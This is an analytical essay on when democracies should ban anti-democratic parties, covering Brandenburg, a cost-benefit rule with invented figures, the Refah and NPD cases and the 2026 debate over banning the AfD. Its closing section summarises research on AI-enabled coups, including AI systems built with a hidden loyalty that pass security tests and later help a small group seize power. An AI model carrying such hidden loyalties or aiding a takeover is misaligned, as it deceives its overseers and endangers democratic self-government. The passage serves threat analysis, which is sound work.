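Eighteen years later, the court heard the case of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television crew to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government went on suppressing the white race, and announced a march on Congress by 400,000 people. Ohio fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

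In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Brandenburg's conviction and held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or crime only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The gravity of the crime makes no difference, so a speech in favour of revolution some day has the same protection as one in favour of trespassing some day.

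For speech, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* rejected Hand's method, though the justices did not admit it. They overruled a decision from 1927, but a footnote presents *Dennis* as if it had rested on the imminence principle. That is hard to reconcile with Vinson's opinion in *Dennis*, where he wrote that the government need not wait until a putsch is about to begin. Justice Douglas, who had dissented in *Dennis*, wrote more frankly in his *Brandenburg* concurrence that the *Dennis* court had distorted the danger test "beyond recognition", and that the threats in such cases were "often loud but always puny". A commentary published with the text of *Brandenburg* describes the case as still the controlling precedent on advocating illegal acts.

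Hand was right that the stakes matter. Few people would want the same threshold for a danger to a shop window as for a danger to all future elections. His formula also weighs the harm done by the restriction, which neither the German nor the Strasbourg court does when it asks how dangerous a party is.

An imminence requirement, such as the one in the *Brandenburg* test, works well only for dangers that the state can still stop at the last minute. The test is right about speech because waiting usually does little harm there. Someone who calls for a riot needs a crowd to start one, other people can argue back in the meantime, and the police can still step in when the crowd begins to move. A judge can also check afterwards whether the crowd was about to act, but nobody can check a forecast about the next ten years. A party that wants to win elections, however, becomes harder to stop as it gets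 closer to winning, and once it governs it may control the police and choose the judges.

### A rule with four quantities

To capture this difference, Hand's formula needs one more term. The state should act if

p × r × H > B

where

- p is the chance that the party will succeed if the state does nothing
- r is the share of that chance that the measure removes, from 0 for a useless measure to 1 for a certain remedy
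- H is the harm if the party succeeds
- B is the cost of the measure, which people bear whether or not the party would have succeeded

The left side is the harm the measure can be expected to prevent. B includes the voters' loss of representation, the damage to open competition between parties, and any backlash. Hand's formula is the special case where r is 1, because he assumed the restriction would avoid the danger.

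The following figures are invented to illustrate the rule. The harm is 100, a ban costs 10, and the party grows for four years.

| | p | r | p × r × H | Result when B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 | Too early |
| Year 2 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 10.5 | Act |
| Year 4 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 9 | Too late |

In year 0 a ban would work well, but there is little danger to remove. By year 4 the danger is six times as great, but the party now has money, local offices and friends in the civil service, so a ban would remove less than a third of its chances. A ban is justified only in year 2. It can come too late because r falls over time. If r stayed at 1, as in Hand's version, the three results would be 5, 15 and 30, and the case for a ban would get stronger every year.

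The window for action is the period in which the left side exceeds B. If p and r change steadily between the dates in the table, the window opens shortly before year 2 and closes about eight months into the fourth year, so it lasts a little under two years. If B rises to 11, a ban is not justified in any of the three years in the table, but there is still a window of less than a year between year 2 and year 4. If B rises to 12, there is no window. A rise of this size is quite possible, because a growing party has more voters who would lose their representatives. Without a window, the right time to act never comes, which is the starker dilemma that Müller reported. On this account, whether a party presents that dilemma depends on the numbers.

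If the state banned a hundred parties in the position of year 2, eighty-five of them would have failed anyway. Of the other fifteen, the bans would stop ten or eleven, and four or five would come to power regardless. Most of the bans would therefore be premature in hindsight, even though the rule supports every one of them. To show that a ban was a mistake, a critic must show both that the party was never going to win and that people could have known this at the time.

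Under this rule, p must reach 12.5% in year 0, about 14% in year 2 and 33% in year 4 to justify a ban. The threshold rises because a ban achieves less as the party gets harder to stop. The two courts do not take this into account when they set their thresholds. Under the potentiality test, judges might well regard the 5% chance in year 0 as a real possibility and ban the party, although the ban would do more than twice as much harm as it could be expected to prevent. Judges who require a chance like Refah's might still not ban the party in year 4.

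### How long the cases take

These dates refer to the moment when a ban takes effect, and the state has to start its case much earlier. In the four main cases the courts needed between eight months and almost five years:

| Party | Application | Judgment | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRP | November 1951 | October 1952 | 11 months |
| KPD | November 1951 | August 1956 | 4 years 9 months |
| Refah | May 1997 | January 1998 | 8 months |
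| NPD, second case | December 2013 | January 2017 | 3 years 1 month |

The German government filed its applications against the SRP and the KPD in the same month, but one case took five times as long as the other. Even an applicant who knows the court well therefore cannot predict when it will rule. Criminal trials are not necessarily quicker. The American Communist leaders waited 15 months for a verdict and another 20 for the Supreme Court's decision. The table leaves out the preparation, which for the second NPD case included withdrawing the state's informants from the party's leadership.

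In the example, with a case as short as Refah's, the state could apply for a ban at any time from early in the second year until the end of the third, and the judgment would still fall within the window. With a case as long as the NPD's, it would have to apply no later than about seven months after year 0, when the party's chance of success is at most 8%. With a case as long as the KPD's, it would have to apply a year before the table begins. If the state waited until year 2, when the figures first support a ban, a case as long as the NPD's would end after year 5, when a ban would presumably do even less than in year 4.

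A test therefore has to cover dangers at least as far ahead as the proceedings will last. If a danger counted as imminent only when it was less than six months away, none of the four judgments would have come in time. This argument supports the loose Strasbourg meaning of "imminent" better than anything in the Refah judgment, although it is weaker for Turkey, whose court was fast, than it would be for Germany. German judges assess a party as it stands on the day of the judgment, so the applicants must guess what it will look like in about three years.

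Longer proceedings make the state rely more on Jackson's "prophecy". A faster court can wait for better evidence and still act in time, so shorter proceedings would reduce both premature and belated action. But a party facing dissolution needs time to answer the evidence. The Turkish court gained some of its speed by sacrificing fairness, since it removed a legal obstacle to the ban a week before the judgment.

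### Waiting to find out more

A state also learns by waiting. Suppose that the 15% chance of success in year 2 is an average over two kinds of party, which nobody can yet tell apart. A third of the parties are still growing and have a 40% chance, while two-thirds have peaked and have a 2.5% chance.

Banning all of them at once prevents 10.5 units of harm per party and causes 10, a gain of 0.5. If the state could find out which parties are rising while r is still 0.7, it would ban only those. Each ban would then prevent 28 units and cause 10, a gain of 18. Only a third of the parties would be banned, so the average gain across all parties would be 6, twelve times the gain from banning them all at once. The other two-thirds would keep their rights.

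But r falls while the state waits. If it has dropped to 0.3 by the time the state can tell the parties apart, the average gain is only about 0.7, hardly better than banning them all at the start. If r is below 0.25, even a ban on only the rising parties does more harm than it prevents, so the state has identified the dangerous parties too late. Some of the rising parties may also have come to power by then.

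Waiting normally keeps both options open, because the state can still ban the party next year. It no longer does so if the party might do something irreversible first. A ban is not fully reversible either, because a court can readmit a party but cannot give voters back the years without representation, and the old organisation will probably have fallen apart. Still, a readmitted party can compete in the next election, whereas the opponents of a party that has abolished elections cannot. Waiting in the general hope that things will become clearer is therefore much harder to defend than waiting for a specific piece of evidence, such as the next regional election or a rival's decision on whether to form a coalition. Waiting for such evidence makes sense if a case begun afterwards would still end in time.

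### Acting while the party is weak

Some writers favour acting as soon as possible. Samuel Issacharoff, an American constitutional scholar, argues in *Types of Threats* (2015) that a party's weakness is no objection to banning it. He compares the party to a cancerous tumour, which surgeons would rather remove while it is small, and adds that intervention is unlikely to succeed once an anti-democratic movement has become a mass party. He accepts that a ban may harden the party's members or win them sympathy, but he treats this as a tactical question, separate from whether the ban is right in principle.

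Issacharoff is right that r falls as a party grows, but his comparison assumes that the tumour will grow if left alone, and most fringe parties never grow. Doctors often watch a small, slow-growing tumour for years, because surgery has side effects and the patient may never need it. Issacharoff says that the decision depends on a proper diagnosis. If that includes the likely course of the disease, he needs an estimate of p, and a party's weakness is relevant to that estimate. Tactics are also hard to separate from principle. A ban is justified only by its purpose, and a ban that makes a party's supporters more dangerous does harm without achieving that purpose.

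The jurist Otto Kirchheimer, who published a book on political justice in 1961, offers a fuller case for early action. According to Schupmann's reading in *Otto Kirchheimer & Militant Democracy*, judges should ask whether an organisation has anti-democratic goals and whether these goals lead its members to act, legally or illegally. They need not ask whether the danger is near or whether the organisation is capable of revolution, so a court can intervene as soon as members start to pursue the goals.

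Kirchheimer also had practical reasons for acting early. Even a marginal party in parliament can obstruct business, bargain with a government that needs its votes, and use public money, immunity from prosecution and a national platform. While the party is small, the ordinary police and courts can deal with it without rushing. If the state waits for an emergency, it will have to rush the case or resort to exceptional measures, which endanger the rule of law that the ban is supposed to protect.

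Kirchheimer answered the objection that a ban on the Nazis in 1932 would have come too late by saying that people should look at an earlier date. The authorities had banned the party after Hitler's failed coup in Munich in November 1923 and let it return in 1925. He asked what would have happened if they had kept the ban, made Hitler serve his full sentence and then deported him to Austria.

This example supports early action less than it seems to. In 1923 the Nazis had just tried to overthrow the state by force. A court could have banned them for that under any of the three tests, so the example is no argument for banning a peaceful fringe party because of its aims. The state's failure came in 1925, when it did not persist with the ban. Rijpkema's *Local Militant Democracy* describes this as typical of the time. It reports that the Weimar Republic imposed 28 party bans, but the authorities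 enforced them poorly and soon lifted most of them. In terms of the rule, r was low even when the parties were small, and acting earlier would not have changed that.

A court can establish a party's aims from speeches and training materials, without having to predict what the party will do. The presumptive test of 1956 worked in this way, and Kirchheimer approved of the rulings against the SRP and the KPD. But a finding that a party is hostile to democracy does not settle whether banning it would do more good than harm. There is also a tension in Kirchheimer's argument, because he thought that a party finds it harder to hide its aims as it grows and has to explain them to recruits. If so, the evidence about a party's aims is weakest when the party is small, and an early ban carries a higher risk of dissolving a party that was merely eccentric.

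Schupmann also records Kirchheimer's doubts about bans. A ban does not address the poverty and insecurity that may have driven people to the party, so it only delays the threat. Former members may turn to scattered violence, while some might have become more moderate if the party had survived. Kirchheimer therefore wanted courts to decide case by case. This is sensible, but a judge who weighs such effects is no longer looking only at the party's aims and actions.

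### Milder measures at lower thresholds

Part of the difficulty is that a ban imposes a heavy burden. A measure with a lower burden (B) can pass the same rule at a lower probability (p). Since 2017, Germany has had such a measure: it can exclude a party from state funding without showing potentiality.

Suppose such a measure does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, and removes a quarter of the party's chances in year 0 and a fifth in year 2. In year 0 it prevents 1.25 units, slightly more than it causes, while a ban would prevent 4 and cause 10. In year 2 it prevents 3, a net gain of 2, while the ban's net gain is only 0.5. The ban passes the rule in year 2, but the milder measure is better. So besides comparing a ban with doing nothing, a state should ask what the ban would add to the milder measures it could take or has already taken.

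Rijpkema proposes another such measure, a local party ban, which would apply only in the municipalities where the party does its damage and would be reviewed by the state after a set period. He imagines a more successful NPD that governs a substantial number of municipalities in one part of the country without using violence. The potentiality test might not allow a nationwide ban on such a party, and the Strasbourg test probably would not. Some German scholars argued during the first NPD case that the law already permits such a local ban, because the Constitutional Court can limit its finding to an independent part of a party. The judges did not discuss this option in 2017.

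Rijpkema thinks that Strasbourg would probably accept a local ban earlier than a national one. He sees the court's requirements as interdependent, so that a less imminent danger can justify a less intrusive measure. He points out that the judges regularly stress how drastic it is to dissolve an "entire" party, though he concedes that one should not read too much into one word. This idea fits the Strasbourg case law on proportionality, but the court has not ruled on a local ban. It is also uncertain how well such a ban would work. The party could hold its meetings in the next town, and voters in the affected municipalities might resent losing a choice that their neighbours still have.

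Rijpkema cites a finding by the political scientist Antonis Ellinas that bears on the problem of slow courts. Ellinas studied the local branches of the NPD, Greece's Golden Dawn and a Slovak far-right party, and his results suggest that their expansion stopped once the state began legal proceedings, even where the case later failed. If this is right, r is above zero long before the judgment. Rijpkema adds that a government acting in good faith cannot start a case it expects to lose just to get this effect.

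Milder measures do harm that is easy to overlook. Because each one has a low B, a state will use it when p is low, mostly against parties that would never have succeeded. At year 0, when p is 5%, that describes 95 out of 100 parties. Botelho and Garoupa warn that rules on matters such as public funding can protect established parties and make it harder for new democratic ones to enter. If a rule affects every newcomer, the total B can be large even though B for each party is modest. Refusing to register a party is the earliest measure, taken when nobody can know much about the party's chances. In Botelho and Garoupa's survey of 37 democracies, only 8% had some form of control before registration, while 76% could sanction a party afterwards for anti-democratic activities.

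An automatic expiry date limits how long a mistaken restriction lasts. The German funding exclusion, for example, lapses unless the state proves its case again. A restriction without an expiry date lasts until someone lifts it, which leaves the established parties to decide whether to readmit their own competitor.

### Who makes the estimates

The most serious objection to the approach is that nobody can measure p or H. In year 2 the result is 10.5 against a threshold of 10, so a 5% reduction in any one of the three factors reverses it. A ban is justified if the chance is 15% but not if it is 14%, and no court can tell these apart. Even the Strasbourg judges resorted to a long-range opinion poll in the Refah case. H has no unit at all, so someone who considers the end of democracy infinitely bad could use the rule to justify banning any party whose chance is above zero.

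Jackson concluded that judges should not try to make this estimate, but then someone else has to make it. When Congress makes a type of party criminal, or a court bans every party with a certain aim, it assumes that the danger always outweighs the harm of suppressing the party, and it does not have to defend that assumption in the individual case. The rule is most useful for showing what each side has to argue. Those who want a ban must explain why the party is dangerous and why a ban would still work, while their opponents must explain why the state could still stop the party later. Rough estimates are good enough when all reasonable ones support the same decision, as they did for the NPD, but the rule cannot settle a case in which they conflict. A court that claims to have calculated the answer in such a case is misleading people.

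The people who make the estimates also have an interest in the result. As a party grows, its real chance of success rises, but it also takes more votes from its rivals, who then have more reason to exaggerate the danger. They are also likely to underestimate B, because most of it falls on voters who are not theirs. Botelho and Garoupa note the concern that governments may use bans against their competitors, and Hogan makes a similar point about vague thresholds.

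Weimar is an example of such a bias, though there it came more from officials and judges than from rival parties. In 1922 the republic passed a law to protect itself, and at first used it mainly against the far right. Schupmann reports that after 1924, conservative prosecutors and judges used it mostly against the Communists and their affiliates. The courts gave one Communist a harsh sentence for high treason because he had recited revolutionary poems, but treated Hitler leniently after an armed coup. The officials who applied the law misjudged which side was the greater threat to the republic, probably in part because of their own sympathies.

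An independent court can correct an exaggerated estimate of the threat a party poses when it rules on an application to ban it, but a court that has to wait for politicians to apply, like Germany's Constitutional Court, cannot act when they underestimate the threat. A rival that is losing votes to the party may apply too early, while one that hopes to govern with it has a reason to call it harmless for as long as possible.

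## The AfD: a party with clear potential and a disputed aim

The Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the NPD in 2017 because the party, though clearly anti-democratic, was far too weak to succeed. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) could plainly win power, but it is disputed whether the party as a whole seeks to abolish the free democratic basic order.

The AfD began in 2013 as a party opposed to eurozone bailouts and has since moved to the far right. It won 20.8% in the 2025 federal election and is the largest opposition party in the Bundestag, as the Czech news site Lidovky.cz reports. By 4 December 2026, none of the three bodies that can apply for a ban had done so.

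### The party's potential

On 6 September 2026 the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany. It holds 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, as many as the conservative CDU, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Left and the Greens combined, according to finanzen.at's *AfD reicht Wahlvorschlag für Siegmund offiziell ein* (2026). The other five belong to the BSW, a small populist party. The vote share comes from a news digest, *AfD could lead a German state for the first time*, which also reports that the AfD came first in Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania this year, with more than 38%.

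By the criteria of 2017, the AfD has little in common with the NPD:

| | NPD at the 2017 judgment | AfD in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest federal election | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Best recent state election | 4.9% (Saxony) | 43.8% (Saxony-Anhalt) |
| Seats in state parliaments | None | 39 of 83 in Saxony-Anhalt alone |
| Help from other parties | None | No coalition, but some votes in a secret ballot |

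The last row refers to 6 October, when an AfD politician became speaker of a state parliament for the first time, as Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *AfD stellt Landtagspräsident* reported. He reportedly received 48 votes, but the AfD and the BSW have only 44 members between them, so at least four members of other parties must have voted for him.

In 2017 the judges counted the other parties' boycott of the NPD as a sign that the NPD was weak. A boycott is much harder to keep up against a party with nearly half the seats, because everyone from the conservatives to the Left has to stay united and a single defector may break it.

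Potentiality requires only that success be possible. Although a state government cannot amend the Basic Law, success is clearly not "entirely unlikely" for a party that has won a fifth of the national vote and come first in two state elections. A state government also runs the police, the schools and a domestic intelligence service. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that intimidation can undermine the constitutional order in a limited area, though it did not decide whether governing one state would count as success.

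The AfD is less certain to meet the Strasbourg imminence test. Its national vote share is close to Refah's in 1995, but Refah was already leading the national government and had a real chance of governing alone.

### The vote for a state premier

Saxony-Anhalt's parliament is due to vote on a new premier on 8 December 2026. If elected, the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, would be the first member of his party to lead a German state. *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (Kissmann, 2026) explains that he needs 42 votes to win in either of the first two rounds, three more than the AfD has. The ballot is secret. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an* reports that 14 of the 15 CDU members plan to leave the chamber in those rounds and that the BSW wants to abstain. The Left has nominated its own candidate, Eva von Angern.

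If both rounds fail, parliament must vote within 14 days on whether to dissolve itself. If it decides against new elections, a third round follows, in which a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. If the BSW abstained again and everyone else voted along party lines, the result would be 39 to 39 and nobody would win. If one CDU member voted for Siegmund instead, he would become premier.

### Does the whole party share the aim?

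On 2 May 2025 the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution (BfV), the domestic intelligence agency, reclassified the AfD from a "suspected case" to a "confirmed right-wing extremist" organisation. DW's *German AfD party labeled 'extremist' by intelligence agency* (2025) reports that the agency cited xenophobic, anti-minority and Islamophobic rhetoric. The agency mainly argued that the AfD defines the German people by ancestry in a way that violates human dignity, and that this view characterises the party as a whole. It had also examined recent election campaigns and the party's links to extremist groups, including its former youth organisation, according to a statement reproduced in VG Köln's *Beschluss vom 26.02.2026* (2026), a decision by Cologne's administrative court.

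The AfD sued, and the agency suspended the new classification until the court had ruled. International IDEA's *Authorities classify the AfD party as ‘right-wing extremist’* (2025) lists possible consequences if the classification stands, including wider surveillance powers and the loss of state funding, which would need a separate ruling by the Constitutional Court.

On 26 February 2026 the Cologne court granted most of the AfD's request for interim protection. The agency must stop calling the party confirmed extremist until a final ruling (Shelton and Hallam, 2026, *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*). The judges were sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the free democratic basic order. But they found, in a passage quoted by the Austrian site news.at, that these efforts did not shape the party enough to give it an anti-constitutional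 tendency overall.

This was a provisional decision about an intelligence label, and it does not bind the Constitutional Court. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants a ban, because a ban requires at least as much proof of the party's aims as the label does. Deutschlandfunk's *Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung* (2026) reports that Armin Schuster, the CDU interior minister of Saxony, says the current debate overlooks how much higher the bar for a ban is.

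At state level, by contrast, five domestic intelligence services classify the AfD's local branch as confirmed extremist. On 1 June 2026 a court in Hanover refused to suspend the higher classification of the Lower Saxony branch, so the state can in principle use more intrusive surveillance against it (Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen 2026). The Hanover and Cologne rulings are compatible, because a party can have extremist branches without being extremist as a whole. Surveillance that relies on informants in the party's leadership could also cause a later ban case to fail, as it did in the first NPD proceedings.

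The most detailed attempt to prove that the whole party is anti-democratic appeared four months after the Cologne decision. In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German organisation that brings constitutional cases, published a legal report based on a year of research and over three million data points. As the International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory* summarises it, the GFF concluded that:

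- the AfD intends to use criminal justice to suppress its opponents, and already intimidates them
- an AfD government would violate the dignity of five groups, including asylum seekers and Germans with a migrant background
- the party has the means to carry out its aims
- an application for a ban would in all likelihood succeed

In its report, the GFF also addresses the question on which the Cologne judges were not convinced. It says the AfD no longer has a faction that publicly and consistently opposes the radicals. The party often expels members, but not those with the most prominent anti-constitutional positions, who in the GFF's view include co-leader Alice Weidel. The party also bars members of listed extremist organisations from joining, but the GFF thinks the list creates a formal distance while cooperation continues.

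The lack of internal opposition is only moderate evidence that members share an aim, since they may keep quiet to protect their careers or because they care more about taxes. Statements by the leadership are much stronger evidence, as they were in the cases against the NPD and Refah. If the GFF is right about Weidel and others at the top, the size of the moderate wing matters less. But the GFF chose its own evidence and argues for one side, and no court has yet heard the AfD's answer to it.

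As a party grows, its potentiality becomes easier to prove, but its aim can become harder to prove. The members of a party of a few thousand may well share one ideology, while a party with millions of voters attracts people for many reasons. Kirchheimer thought a growing party finds it harder to hide its aims. The case of the AfD suggests that it may also become harder to tell which aims are the party's own.

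Applicants who sought to exclude the AfD from state funding instead of banning it would not have to prove potentiality, but they would still have to prove its disputed aims.

### How an application would work

An ordinary majority of the Bundestag can decide to apply for a ban. The SPD, the Greens and the Left have about 270 of the 630 seats, so they need dozens of votes from the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU. The Bundesrat needs 35 of its 69 votes. Each state votes as a block, and coalition governments usually abstain when the partners disagree, which has the same effect as voting no. The CDU and CSU also lead the federal government, the third body that can apply, so they can probably stop an application by any of the three routes.

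The Constitutional Court lets the party respond, then decides whether the application is strong enough for a full hearing. Six of the panel's eight judges must then vote for a ban, so three can prevent it.

If the Bundestag applied for a ban in March 2027, a case as short as the SRP's would end in February 2028, before the next regular federal election, due in early 2029. A case as long as the second NPD case would end in April 2030, after that election. The AfD case would probably be long, because the judges would have to examine a lot of evidence and the conduct of many branches.

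### The case for applying now

Georg Maier, the SPD interior minister of Thuringia, says the constitution requires an application to ban the AfD. He concedes he isn't completely certain it would succeed, but says the proceedings should not be treated as a test of political courage. After the GFF's report, more than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars urged the Bundestag and the government to apply before "it is too late". The Green leaders in the Bundestag wrote that no further warnings were needed, but one of them, Katharina Dröge, later said her party would apply only with a safe majority (*Grüne*, news report, 10 September 2026). The campaign group Campact has collected over a million signatures for examining a ban (*Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot*, Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

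Maier's claim of a constitutional obligation is hard to reconcile with the KPD case, in which the court left the government to decide whether to apply for a ban. Boris Rhein, the CDU premier of Hesse, gives a more practical reply, warning that proceedings could take several years and still fail. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running chronicle of the debate, records his reference to the NPD.

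A failed application to ban the AfD would be worse than the failed one against the NPD. The NPD escaped a ban, but the court found that it was working against the constitution. If the AfD won because the judges could not establish that it had an unconstitutional aim, it could tell voters that Germany's highest court had cleared it. Supporters of an application might answer that if the party has no such aim, voters ought to know. That is a good answer to people who fear only embarrassment, but a weaker one if the evidence is merely incomplete and would be better in two years.

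### The case for waiting

The CDU's state interior ministers would rather not discuss a ban until the Cologne court has decided the main case. The hearing is due to begin on 10 March 2027. Jan Redmann, Brandenburg's interior minister, says that not even the first step has been taken, because the classification of the national party is not in force (Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026)). A ban does not legally require the classification. But it is reasonable to wait for a specific ruling on the disputed question, and three months is a short wait.

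If the CDU means to wait for a final judgment, it could be waiting for years, because the losing side may appeal.

Preparing an application while the Cologne case continues would save some of that time. Two days after the election in Saxony-Anhalt, Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, proposed a joint federal and state working group to examine every legal option without a predetermined outcome. He called a ban the last resort. Hamburg's state parliament then called for a quick review of a possible ban (RTL's *Hamburgische Bürgerschaft für schnelle Prüfung eines AfD-Verbots* (2026)). Eva Högl, Bremen's SPD interior senator, wanted such a working group to prepare an application and assess its chances (Deutschlandfunk's *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026)).

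The interior ministers met in Hamburg from 2 to 4 December but did not agree to set up a working group. Knauth (2026), in *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss*, quotes the chairman, Hamburg's Andy Grote, as saying that they had arranged no further steps. This seems a mistake even from the CDU's point of view. A working group would need few resources, would not commit anyone to an application and might conclude that the evidence is too weak. Its opponents may fear that it would create pressure to apply regardless of its findings, but that pressure already exists.

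### The case against a ban at any time

Alexander Dobrindt, the federal interior minister and a CSU politician, thinks the aim should be to govern the AfD away rather than ban it, which finanzen.at's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) describes as his familiar position. Rhein wants to build "bridges to the middle" for people drawn to the AfD. The CSU's leader, Markus Söder, warns that ban proceedings could make the party a martyr. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor on the German Ethics Council, does not rule out bans in principle, but fears that this one would damage trust in the state and fail to address the issues that attract voters to the AfD, such as migration and the economy.

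Rostalski is right that a ban would not remove the reasons for the party's success, but no ban does that. Its purpose is to prevent the abolition of democracy while other people deal with those reasons. Dobrindt's alternative, "governing away" the party, has a poor record in Saxony-Anhalt, where the CDU led the government and still fell from 37.1% in 2021 to 17.2% in 2026. One state proves little, and better government might have produced a better result, but supporters of this approach need to set a date by which they would admit that it had failed.

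Chancellor Friedrich Merz has stayed between these positions. In August he called the hurdles for a ban "very, very high" but remained open to calls to ban at least the party's ethnic-nationalist part. Huld (2026) reports in *Die AfD ist hier der Star* that after the September election Merz hinted in the Bundestag at grounds for proceedings.

Correctiv cites an online INSA poll of 1,000 adults from late May 2026, in which 47% opposed a ban, 38% supported one and 15% were undecided. The result suggests that a ban would meet resistance well beyond the AfD's own voters, though it has no bearing on whether the party is unconstitutional. The poll came before the GFF's report and the Saxony-Anhalt election, so opinion may have changed since.

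### Banning only part of the party

In August 2026 the defence minister, Boris Pistorius (SPD), and Baden-Württemberg's Green premier, Cem Özdemir, proposed proceedings against the AfD's *völkisch* (ethnic-nationalist) wing, focusing on the branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. According to ntv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026), they did not expect a ban on the whole party. The Green politician Irene Mihalic wants proceedings against the entire AfD instead (*Grüne drängen auf Verbotsverfahren gegen gesamte AfD* (2026)).

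Which of them is right depends on whether the extremists define the party, which is disputed. If the Cologne judges are correct that they do not, a partial ban targets the people who pose the danger and spares most AfD voters elsewhere. If the GFF is correct, the party has no moderate part to spare, and the national leadership could rebuild the banned branches' influence from outside.

However, a partial ban would still be a serious measure in the states concerned. If Saxony-Anhalt's rules on lost seats work like the federal ones, nearly half the seats in its parliament could be left empty, and the parties that lost the election would have a majority.

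### Decay without a plan

Almeida Ribeiro (2024), a Portuguese constitutional lawyer, argues in *As Good as It Gets* that party bans miss the most serious threat. To ban a party, a court needs conclusive evidence of planned action with some prospect of success, but he thinks democracies today are more likely to decay gradually as skilled demagogues exploit alienation and anxiety. His remedy is what John Stuart Mill called "a strong barrier of moral conviction", which means citizens have to defend the constitution in public debate because courts cannot do it for them.

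Suppose an AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt fills vacancies with loyalists, stops grants to associations that criticise it and leaves a few judgeships empty. Each decision could be legal, and other parties have done similar things. It might take ten years before anyone could say that fair competition had ended, and nobody could identify the day it ended.

German case law partly answers the objection. Since even lawful steps can count as "seeking", a court can ban a party for planning democratic decay. The court needs evidence of the plan, which is why the GFF's claim that the AfD intends to prosecute its opponents is so important. The objection still holds for decay that nobody planned, or to which several parties contributed. Almeida Ribeiro's remedy is also difficult, because public conviction is weakest where the party has the most support.

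### How late is it?

The time for an effective ban may be running out. An AfD government in Saxony-Anhalt would control the state's four votes in the Bundesrat and would never cast them for a ban application. This would change little at first, because the state's CDU-led government was not going to support an application either, but each further state the AfD governed would take away more potential votes. Maier considers the AfD's seat on the committee that oversees Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence service an enormous security risk. Weidel herself expects an application in 2027.

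Officials are preparing in case the AfD takes office in a state. The Bundestag has passed a bill that would let the intelligence services restrict cooperation with individual states if vital security interests are at risk. The 16 state interior ministers have dropped their unanimity rule, so 13 of them can now decide without an AfD colleague's consent. These measures limit the damage the party could do without taking anything away from its voters, but they do not protect people whom an AfD state government might mistreat.

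This does not mean that Germany should have banned the AfD years ago. The Nazis had attempted a coup before they became a mass party, whereas the AfD radicalised as it grew. An application to ban the party in its first years would probably have failed because it lacked an anti-democratic aim, and even in 2026 the Cologne judges were not persuaded that the whole party had one. The evidence of such a party's aims may become strong enough only when the party is already too big to ban easily. In that case, the period in which Germany could have acted may have been very short, or may never have existed.

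If Siegmund becomes premier, his government's conduct will provide evidence of the party's aim that no report can. Prosecuting opponents or dismissing officials for their ancestry would be strong evidence of the disputed aim. Several years of lawful government would count in the party's favour, though perhaps not much, since the Strasbourg judges gave Refah little credit for its moderation in office. Because Germany is a federation, the rest of the country could observe this while the Constitutional Court remained out of the AfD's control, but the people of Saxony-Anhalt would suffer any harm the government did.

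## When the threat rests on AI capability and not on popular support

A capability-based threat to democracy rests on what an actor can do with AI systems, not on how many people support it, so a group could become dangerous without any change in election results. The strength of a party like the AfD is not in dispute, because it consists of votes, which the state counts and publishes. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on such figures in the NPD case, as the European Court of Human Rights did in the Refah case.

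### What votes measure

Votes are good evidence partly because a party cannot hide them and because they usually change slowly. The Federal Constitutional Court could track the NPD's support over half a century. In its early years the party won between 5.8% and 9.8% of the vote in seven western states and had 61 members of state parliaments. It entered Saxony's parliament with 9.2% in 2004, stayed in with 5.6% in 2009 and lost its seats there in 2014. Its membership had fallen to 3,240 by 1996, rose to 7,014 in 2007 and was down to 5,048 at the end of 2013. Even if the latest figures had reached a judge a year late, they would still have given a fairly accurate picture of the party's support.

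Votes also give some indication of how much cooperation a party can expect. To abolish democracy, a party needs officials who will draft its orders, police who will carry them out and soldiers who will not intervene. A party with 1% of the vote probably has few such people, so even if its leaders occupied the chancellery, most of the staff would ignore them.

Votes have never been a complete measure of a threat to democracy, however. In Chile, the coalition of the socialist president Salvador Allende won 44% in the congressional elections of March 1973, up from 36% in 1970. Six months later the army overthrew him and ended 46 years of democratic rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the coup as a precedent for a sudden takeover by AI, but concedes that humans carried out all of it. The generals could act without voters' support,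 but they needed thousands of soldiers to obey them, and some of those soldiers could have refused or warned the government. Coups without broad support have therefore been possible mainly for people who already command troops.

### How AI could replace cooperation

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They describe three ways in which a very small group might seize power:

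- A political or military leader replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- The head of an AI project builds systems with a hidden loyalty, which pass the state's security tests and later help to carry out a coup.
- A few people in a company or a government keep the most advanced capabilities to themselves, and use them for strategy, persuasion, weapons development or hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

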